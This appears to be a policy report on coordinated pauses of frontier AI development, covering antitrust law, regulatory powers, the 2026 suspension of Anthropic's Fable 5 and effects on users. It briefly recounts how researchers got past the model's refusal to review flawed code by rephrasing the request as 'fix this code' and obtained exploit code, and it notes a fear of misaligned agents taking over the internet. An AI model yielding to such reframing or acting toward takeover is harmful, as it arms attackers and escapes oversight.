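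A shared safety standard becomes more like a limit on output if developers promise not to release a model until it meets the standard. A standard can also be unlawful because it is too low. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology for reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that AI developers could face a similar charge if they agreed not to adopt safety measures. A standard should therefore set a minimum and let each developer exceed it.

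Felstead considers a shared auditor, as in the coordinated pausing scheme, more defensible than a direct agreement because each developer signs its own contract with the auditor. But one company's failed test would still keep another's product off the market. Separate contracts with the same intermediary also do not always protect companies from antitrust suits. In two recent cases, plaintiffs claimed that rival casino hotels had used the same software to keep room prices high. Legal 500 reports that one federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case in 2025, while another revived the Atlantic City case in July 2026. The second court noted that the hotels allegedly supplied confidential data to the software, knowing that their competitors did too. An AI auditor would not set prices, but it would receive confidential information from every developer and tell them when to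 stop.

A signed promise by several developers not to release new models before 1 March is the hardest arrangement to defend. A US court could condemn it per se, without considering why the developers made it. In Europe, it would fall within the treaty's examples of prohibited agreements, and the developers would have to rely on the exception.

The fixed date weakens their case, because the promise would keep a model off the market until March even if its developer had solved the problem in January. A halt that ended for each model when it passed a safety test would be easier to present as necessary, if the court were willing to hear the argument.

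### Asking for permission

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between developers, and that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work on safety.

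Amodei and Altman were partly talking about different things. The Los Angeles Times reported that Amodei hoped the leading developers could agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Such limits are close to what the Sherman Act forbids. Altman's reply was about work that would give the public confidence in AI safety. A company can do much of that work by itself, such as giving evaluators access. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver just to talk about it.

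The Justice Department had been watching such contacts since at least the spring. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of its antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would still pursue unlawful collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

Officials answered Amodei within days. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers to new competitors. Two days later Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, said the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, but none had yet asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar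 reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This goes well beyond the narrow waiver Amodei had described. By early December, the government appears not to have granted either one or issued the updated antitrust guidance.

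The main legal routes differ in who would have to act and whom they would bind:

| Route | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| New agency guidance | The department and the FTC explain which cooperation they accept | It guides courts but does not bind them |
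| Standards body | Developers write common tests through an organisation with its own rules | It does not legalise a promise to delay products |
| Exemption by statute | Congress protects specified agreements from antitrust claims | It could shelter a cartel |
| Legal duty to halt | A law or an official acting under it tells each developer to stop | Congress would have to pass the law first |

Competition lawyers mostly favour guidance. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked its panel of experts about an agreement between AI companies to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, and several wanted review letters or other guidance. One thought that a standards body could work within existing law. Another warned that officials should not weigh safety gains against lost competition, because the *Professional Engineers*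 case may forbid it and they might end up considering many other social and economic goals too.

Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing, but it would leave companies that halt together exposed to private lawsuits like the one in California. Felstead calls a legal duty the cleanest solution, because obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy. The White House accord would probably not provide the same protection. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", which is not a legal command.

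### When a state can enforce a company's own promise

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. If a developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A clear promise in the framework to halt would therefore have some legal force in California.

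SB 53 does not require a developer's framework to include a promise to pause. A developer can also change its framework, though it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The penalty for a violation is small compared with the revenue a frontier model can bring in, and the statute does not expressly authorize any official to order a halt.

OpenAI and Anthropic both cover their legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic, for example, wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, as Mowshowitz points out. A pause clause that appears only in the voluntary policy is therefore probably not enforceable under SB 53, though a company that lied about following it could face other claims.

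New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the California law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, so New York will be able to punish a developer for departing from its own framework but not for releasing a dangerous model while following it.

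### The EU's power to restrict or withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on providers that do not comply.

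Under the same article, the Commission may open a dialogue with a provider before demanding anything. If the provider offers to take measures against a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models), the Commission can make the offer legally binding. It could do this separately with several developers, and none of them would have to promise its rivals anything.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a safety framework. Its signatories say they will go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. As in the Seoul commitments, each company defines for itself what is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on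 safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

These powers are better suited to a release hold or a withdrawal than to a training pause. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but a US developer could still sell it elsewhere. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission might therefore have difficulty ordering what the code promises about development.

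### What Amodei's proposals would add in the United States

Amodei has asked for progressively stronger US government powers. Until 2025, Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws such as SB 53 and RAISE. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed treating frontier models more like aircraft. Outside experts would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then "block or deter" deployment of a model with unacceptable risks. Amodei wanted to limit this authority to those dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

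Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that his November proposal would also require developers to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally. Officials could stop training, internal use or general release under clear procedures. They could also stop a model that reached a given level of capability without the matching safety and security. Officials could use these powers to impose training pauses and release holds on several developers at once.

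The mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days is a narrower measure. During that time, a developer could not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The wait would apply only to models with a large gain in capability and would not in itself delay their release.

If each model helped to build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations of models a year, a 60-day wait six, and Anthropic's present 14-day wait 26. The real numbers would be lower because training also takes time. The rule would therefore matter most if AI began to improve itself very quickly. A developer might try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a large gain, so the law would have to measure progress over several models.

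Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that its reports and tests would restrain an unwilling company. He thinks xAI or Meta could easily satisfy a requirement for risk reports without being careful, and that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could do the same if they chose. The power to stop a model partly addresses this problem, provided that the agency has enough expertise and independence to reject a weak report and act on it.

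Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed the federal rules. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national requirements. Lehane wrote in a post, described in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), that the company would seek compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", but he did not say who should have the power to stop it.

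### Why the Trump administration opposes a slowdown

President Trump has rejected the main reason for a halt, calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. His administration also argues that light regulation encourages innovation and keeps the United States ahead of China. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel.

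The administration prefers companies to police themselves. On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies that use AI, and said it would not act as a "general regulator" of the technology. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the guidance draws on the White House accord in asking companies for rigorous internal controls. A company that ignored the accord might therefore find it harder to persuade prosecutors that it had been careful. But the guidance creates no new legal obligations, and unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not in itself make the company criminally liable.

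This opposition to a general slowdown has not stopped the government from intervening against a single company, as when it briefly suspended Anthropic's models in June.

On China, Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the American lead and the length of the slowdown. It is more persuasive for a 90-day wait than for a year-long halt.

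A US law could not bind Chinese developers. Amodei thinks governments could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks testing models before release would be harder to agree on, a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still, and a slowdown or pause of AI development as a whole hardest. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told the Associated Press that the coordination needed for a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily objected to Amodei's plan for a different reason, comparing it to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

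## What happens to users when several models are withdrawn at once?

When a developer withdraws a model, its users switch to another one or go without. Switching is fairly easy if only one developer has withdrawn its models, but harder if the alternatives are gone too. Frontier developers appear never to have withdrawn their models together, so the best evidence comes from June 2026, when a US government order cut customers off from two of Anthropic's models for almost three weeks, and from days when several AI services happened to fail at the same time.

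### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping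 US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

The department did not publish the letter or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concluded that the department had most likely used its power to tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence.

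The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review code with known or planted flaws for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

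In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic found that every other model it tried could do the same, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. If the government had applied the same standard to all developers, several would have had to withdraw models at once.

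The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic passed these to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 and were to pay separately for it after 7 July. Anthropic later extended their access to 12 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

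The suspension is useful evidence about what customers do when a model disappears without warning. It did not test a voluntary pause commitment, because the government imposed it on one company, which obeyed but disagreed, and Anthropic's own policy had not called for a halt.

### Where the customers went

Businesses first had to find out where they were using the models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to identify internal tools, sales platforms and customer workflows that called either model, and to disable or reroute them. Some software switches to a vendor's newest model automatically, so a company could have come to depend on Fable 5 without choosing it.

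Few companies can have depended heavily on Fable 5, because it had been on sale for only three days. For this reason, the research firm Forrester judged that Anthropic's direct losses were limited, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of how the suspension affected Anthropic's position. Some customers who had upgraded their plans to get Fable 5 could reportedly claim partial refunds if they cancelled by 20 June, though Tech Jacks Solutions noted that this conflicted with Anthropic's standard terms.

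The study also measured traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Anthropic's share of the text sent to models there was 19.1% in the week before Fable 5's launch, 20.7% in the launch week and 17.6% in the last full week of June. OpenAI's share rose from 2.9% to 4.5% between the launch week and the end of the month. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), gained the most, rising from zero to 6.7%.

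Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, four days after the suspension, and would have attracted users anyway, so the suspension may not explain all of the apparent large move from Anthropic to Z.ai. Chen and Soni of Reuters cite a RAND estimate that Chinese models' share of global use rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025, when no leading American model had been withdrawn. On OpenRouter, the volume of Chinese models grew sevenfold between March and August 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, so the suspension fell in the middle of a longer trend.

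Whether Anthropic's traffic fell also depends on the starting week. It dropped from 5.95 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in the week Fable 5 launched to 5.63 trillion at the end of June. But it had been only about 4.6 trillion in the week before the launch, so Anthropic lost only part of the increase that Fable 5 had brought.

Anthropic's accounts show no clear sign of lasting damage. Its revenue in the three months after the suspension was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous three. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz considered this growth slow by the company's standards, but he mainly blamed the relative quality of its models and Fable 5's data retention rules.

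### When the substitutes go too

Customers could easily switch from Fable 5 because almost every other model was still running. If several developers withdraw their models at once, the remaining developers must serve more people with the computing power they already have.

Suppose developers with a share *s* of all use withdraw their models, and all their users move to the remaining developers. The remaining developers previously handled 1 − *s* of the total and must now handle all of it, so their load grows by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*).

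| Share withdrawn | Extra load if all users switch | Extra load if half switch |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 13% |
| 40% | 67% | 33% |
| 60% | 150% | 75% |
| 70% | 233% | 117% |
| 80% | 400% | 200% |

Each withdrawal adds more load to the remaining developers than the one before. With five developers of equal size, one withdrawal raises the load on each of the others by 25%, two raise it by 67%, and three by 150%.

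At the end of June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 29.4% of the traffic on OpenRouter. If all three had withdrawn all their models, the other companies would have had to carry about 42% more traffic, compared with 21% if only Anthropic had. Most of the displaced traffic would have gone to Chinese companies, which already handled about two thirds of the total. These figures are a poor guide to the wider market, because people who use ChatGPT directly do not go through OpenRouter. A withdrawal that included ChatGPT would displace a far larger share of all AI use than OpenAI's 4.5% share of OpenRouter traffic.

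The formula gives an upper limit on the extra load on rivals for a given share, because some users would wait and others would switch to an older model from the same developer, running on the chips that had served the withdrawn one. The formula also treats all requests as needing the same computing power, although a long coding task needs far more than a short question.

Displaced users would not spread evenly across the remaining models. On 16 and 17 June, as Z.ai was launching GLM-5.2, traffic to its little-used predecessor, GLM-5.1, jumped from about 63 billion tokens a day to 231 billion and then 345 billion. Two days later it had collapsed. The study could not establish whether people or automatic routing software had caused the jump, but a provider facing such a surge has little time to add machines.

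An incident at OpenAI on 14 July shows on a small scale what happens when less capacity has to handle the same traffic. A configuration change sent ChatGPT's web traffic to a smaller group of machines, which became overloaded. Some users could not sign in or start a chat for about 40 minutes, until OpenAI reversed the change. A joint withdrawal would have no such quick fix, because the missing capacity would belong to companies that had chosen to stop.

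### Days when several services failed together

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT were all disrupted at the same time for 93 minutes, as Ticong (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Claude and Grok failed first, within minutes of each other, and ChatGPT followed more than an hour later. All three were working again by early afternoon US Eastern time.

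The order of events is consistent with users switching from Claude and Grok to ChatGPT and overloading it, but the companies gave other explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Tauschek reports in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* that outside monitors also saw more failures than usual in Google's Gemini service for developers. He thinks displaced users and automatic retries of failed requests may have strained the alternatives, or that the failures may have been unrelated.

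An earlier case is somewhat clearer evidence of overload. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all failed on the same morning, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Perplexity showed visitors a message that it was over capacity after a surge in requests. Google's Gemini mostly kept working, so any overload did not spread to every service.

Outages are an imperfect guide to withdrawals. They end within hours, so most people can wait, and businesses have little reason to switch suppliers. An outage can also take down a company's old and new models together, whereas a developer that withdraws a model for safety reasons can leave the older ones running.

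Many firms plan to switch to a second AI company if the first one fails. Ticong points out that this works only if they have set up the switch beforehand, including the permissions and the transfer of ongoing work, and that it fails if both companies are down. To prepare for a joint withdrawal, a firm would need a fallback that the withdrawal does not cover, such as an older model or one from a company outside the agreement.

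### Withdrawing a model and holding one back

Holding back a new model disrupts users much less than withdrawing an existing one, because they keep everything they already have. At the end of June, while Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 models to only about twenty government-vetted partners, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). OpenAI's other customers had to wait until July for the new models, but their software still worked.

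A release hold can still send customers elsewhere. Some experts who spoke to Chen and Soni thought the delay of GPT-5.6, like the suspension of Fable 5, had increased demand for GLM-5.2. A customer choosing a supplier for the coming year may consider the models it expects the supplier to release as well as those already available.

The disruption from a withdrawal also depends on how much people use the newest models. In August, Fable 5 accounted for only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, less than the older and cheaper Opus 4.8, according to spending data from 70,000 companies reported by Gizmodo. Tunguz (2026), an investor, found that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models that were not state of the art. If all the state-of-the-art models on OpenRouter were withdrawn and their users switched to the remaining models, those models would have to process about 19%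 more tokens. That increase would be manageable compared with the effects of several companies shutting down completely.

Some users would lose more than usage volume suggests. Tunguz notes that the best models still have an advantage in designing software and its security. A firm that uses an expensive model for a few difficult tasks may have no good replacement for it, even if cheaper models handle everything else.

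### What happens to safeguards when users switch

An Anthropic customer who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 got a less capable model, but Anthropic could still screen requests and close accounts. Customers who switched to GLM-5.2 could run it on their own machines, where Z.ai can't monitor its use or withdraw it.

Anthropic had supervised the use of Fable 5 unusually closely, requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Z.ai, by contrast, had not published a safety framework by the end of 2025, according to METR.

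When users switch to open-weight models after a withdrawal, most of them pose little additional danger. A company that writes accounting software with GLM-5.2, for example, is no more dangerous than before. A determined attacker could download an open-weight model even if no other models were withdrawn. The clearer downside is that more companies build their tools around models that no developer can later restrict.

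This shift has limits. Chen and Soni report that banks and other regulated businesses in Europe and the United States may refuse Chinese models regardless of quality, and that moving a large company's AI systems usually takes several months. Start-ups and smaller firms move faster. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement". GLM-5.2 also saves less money than its price suggests, because it used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 needed 16,000, according to *Quantitative Analysis*.

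A joint withdrawal would weaken some of these limits. In June a bank that did not want a Chinese model could choose from several American ones. If those had also been withdrawn, it would have had to accept the Chinese model, run an older open-weight one or go without. A longer withdrawal would give more companies time to finish switching models.

### Defenders without their tools

Security specialists objected most strongly to the June order. Two days after the order, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asked the government to lift it. More than 100 people signed the group's letter, *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, according to SC Media. They argued that the order took the best models away from people who fix software, while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind and outside the reach of US law.

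Moussouris added that removing the disputed ability would make the model worse at defence. Someone who repairs a program has to find the flaw, fix it and test the repair, and an attacker can learn from the same test.

The letter's signatories also wrote that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at finding flaws and that many signatories used other models every day, which weakens their case. If so, losing Fable 5 for a few weeks cannot have hurt them very much. If Fable 5 was in fact much better than the alternatives, attackers who could get around its safeguards also lost a useful tool.

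The argument is stronger for Mythos 5. Anthropic described it as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and had given it only to vetted defenders. Suspending it therefore took the tool away only from defenders, unless an attacker had stolen access.

After a joint withdrawal, defenders could no longer switch to another leading developer. Attackers who relied on the withdrawn models would lose access to them too, but attackers who used open-weight models would be unaffected. Whether defenders would be worse off depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the withdrawn models and whether vetted defenders can keep access to the withdrawn models.

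### How to soften a withdrawal

The June order took effect immediately, which left customers no time to prepare. A few days' notice would let a hospital or a software company test a replacement and move its work. The open letter asked the government to give developers time to fix a problem before acting. But notice also helps anyone who is misusing the model, so it is more suitable for a danger that grows slowly than for an attack already under way.

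A developer can exempt critical users only if it already knows who they are. Anthropic had to cut off American customers, whom the order did not cover, because it could not tell them apart from foreigners. If it had verified some accounts in advance, it could have kept them running. The staged return was easier to arrange because the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were few and known to the government. Each exemption leaves a dangerous model in use somewhere, so the list of exempt users has to be short.

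A developer could also phase a withdrawal by refusing new customers first and then lowering usage limits, much as Anthropic limited Fable 5 to half of the weekly allowance when it returned. Several developers acting together could stagger their dates to give the remaining services time to add capacity. They could also agree to keep their older models running, which would probably help the most people because it would reduce the share of use that has to move.

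Some withdrawals may be unnecessary. After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models gave the same results. With such a scale, developers and officials could keep a model in service while they fixed a minor weakness, and withdraw models only for serious ones. Anthropic has an interest in such a rule, but customers would benefit too.

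### The pressure to restart

A developer that withdraws alone risks losing its customers for good. In June, as Anthropic prepared its share listing, Fortune (2026) wrote that investors now had to consider that the government could switch off the company's main product overnight. Anthropic warned investors that the government could take similar action again and damage its reputation with customers and partners, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

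Sympathy for the company also faded. *Quantitative Analysis* followed two online forums, where anger at the government peaked on the day of the order. By 2 July, complaints about Anthropic's business decisions had overtaken that anger, after users learned of the limits and extra charges on the returning model. Forum posts are a rough measure of opinion, but they suggest that customers judge a developer partly by the terms on which it brings a model back.

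In a joint withdrawal, customers cannot leave one participant for another, so each company has less reason to fear that waiting will cost it market share. The total pressure to end the halt could still be greater. More than 100 security specialists protested in June even though they had other good models to use. If those models had also been withdrawn, many more people would have had a reason to complain, and they would probably have complained to the government or whoever could end the halt.

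Companies outside the agreement would weaken its protection, because customers could still move to them. The protection would also end suddenly if one participant restarted early, because the other participants' customers could switch to it that same day. Each developer still waiting would then face the same pressure as if it had withdrawn its models alone. The first to return might struggle to serve everyone. If it had a fifth of the market before the halt and all customers came to it at once, it would need five times its former capacity.

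## Does a joint halt reduce risk more than one developer's halt?

A joint halt usually delays the most capable AI for longer than one developer's halt does, because it leaves no close rival free to take the lead. But if the leading developer is well ahead and the halt is short, having the others halt too may add no delay. Whether the delay lowers risk depends on who keeps working and on what the halted developers do with the time.

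### How much delay a halt buys

Suppose the halted developers stop for *P* months, and the nearest developer outside the halt is *g* months behind the leader. The outsider reaches each new level of capability *g* months after the leader would have without the halt, and the halted leader reaches it *P* months late. Whichever developer gets there first sets the frontier, so the halt delays the frontier by the smaller of *P* and *g*.

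Take a leader with rivals two and three months behind it and an outsider nine months behind.

| Who halts | Delay from a 1-month halt | From a 4-month halt | From a 12-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest rival alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The leader alone | 1 month | 2 months | 2 months |
| The leader and the nearest rival | 1 month | 3 months | 3 months |
| All three | 1 month | 4 months | 9 months |

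If the leader halts alone for four months, its nearest rival catches up after two months and then moves ahead. The last two months of the halt don't delay the frontier, and the leader restarts in third place. If all three developers halt for four months, the developer outside the halt cannot catch up in time, so the frontier is delayed by four months and the three keep their order.

The outsider is then only five months behind, so a second joint halt could gain five months at most. However many times the three developers stop, they cannot gain more than nine months in total. Slowing down has the same limit. At half speed they would stay ahead for 18 months but make nine months' worth of progress in that time, so the delay is again nine months.

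### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that everyone outside the halt advances at the leader's usual speed, copies nothing from the leader and does not speed up when the leader stops. It also assumes that the halted developers resume at their old pace.

Developers advance at different speeds, largely because some have more computing power than others. A developer outside the halt that is nine months behind and advances at half the leader's speed needs 18 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. Automated research could instead help followers catch up sooner. If it doubles a follower's speed, the follower covers a six-month gap in three months.

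A joint halt is more effective than the formula suggests because it also slows developers who copy the halted companies' models. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that Chinese developers stay close behind American ones partly through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. If all the American companies halt, there are no new American models to imitate. This is why the AI Futures Project expects China to need about a year to catch up with a halted United States, although it puts the present lead at only four to eight months. A halt by one company slows Chinese developers much less, because they can imitate the next American company's models.

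Theft would close the gap at once, and the group considers American companies far from secure against state hackers. It thinks slowing down while rapidly improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead by the time AI surpasses people.

Developers outside a halt may also speed up when they see a chance to win. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Chinese developers would find it harder to speed up, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn that into useful computing power. Its companies also struggle to recruit from the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions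 in 2025.

Finally, halted developers may make up lost time. If they spend a four-month halt preparing data and improving algorithms, and then make up two months soon after restarting, the halt delays the frontier by only two months.

### How far apart the developers are

Amodei estimates that the American lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months and that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another, WPXI reported. A developer can misjudge its own lead. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, according to EM360Tech. About three months later, OpenAI released Astra, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser.

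Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary more. Chinese models were an average of seven months behind the American frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the best Chinese model so far, and placed it level with GPT-5, a model eight months older. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek's model nearly matched the best American ones only in mathematics.

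The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap. In July it put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The gap may have widened since. Ahmed (2026) wrote on 27 November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, still-maturing domestic chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

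Stanford University's AI Index contradicts all of these, calling the performance gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by just 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026). But a small difference in scores can represent a long lag. A leading model from December 2025 scored about 152 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones on that index by an average of eight points this year, which amounted to four months.

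These comparisons mostly cover models that people outside the companies can use. When an American developer withholds its best model, the measured gap shrinks even though the developer is as far ahead as before.

If the leading US company is roughly two months ahead of its US rivals and seven months ahead of Chinese developers, a four-month halt would delay the frontier by two months if only the leader stops and by four if the leading US companies all stop. A year-long halt would still delay it by only two months if the leader stops alone, but by seven if they all stop, or about 12 if Chinese developers slow down because they lack models to copy.

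Anthropic's six-week delay is shorter than either gap. If Anthropic leads by two months, its delay holds back the frontier by the full six weeks, even if no other developer halts. The delay has no effect on the frontier if another company is already ahead.

Small delays could matter. In September Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. A two-month delay would push that back to eight to 14 months. But he hoped for "an extra year or two". One American company could gain far less time than that by stopping, and all of them together probably couldn't gain that much unless China stopped too.

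Amodei accepts this limit. Qian quotes his warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded from US policy that the implicit answer is as large as possible. If so, the United States would never consider its lead large enough to slow down.

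### Release holds and internal progress

If a developer withholds a model for four months but keeps training, it delays public access without delaying its own progress. When the hold ends, its staff may have a model four months more advanced than the one it releases.

Staff can also use the withheld model to build the next one. To test how useful its models would be for this, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of five months earlier. Mythos Preview was the most helpful model in the test, and the public could not use it. At moments when researchers had chosen well, the models did better only about 20%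 of the time.

OpenAI reported in September that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown the same day (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). A joint halt on releases alone, which Elon Musk thought more realistic than slower research, would let all of this work continue. Anthropic went somewhat further in November by also postponing the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to UNN.

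A release hold is better suited to preventing misuse by customers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 serious software flaws within weeks. Anthropic noted that repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. The defenders' head start lasts until another developer releases a comparable model, so a joint release hold would give them more time for repairs than Anthropic could alone.

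### What one developer can achieve alone

Anthropic argued in June that a lone pause would mainly change who leads, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". That danger depends on the halted developer being more careful than whoever overtakes it. If the new leader is just as careful, the change mainly affects shareholders.

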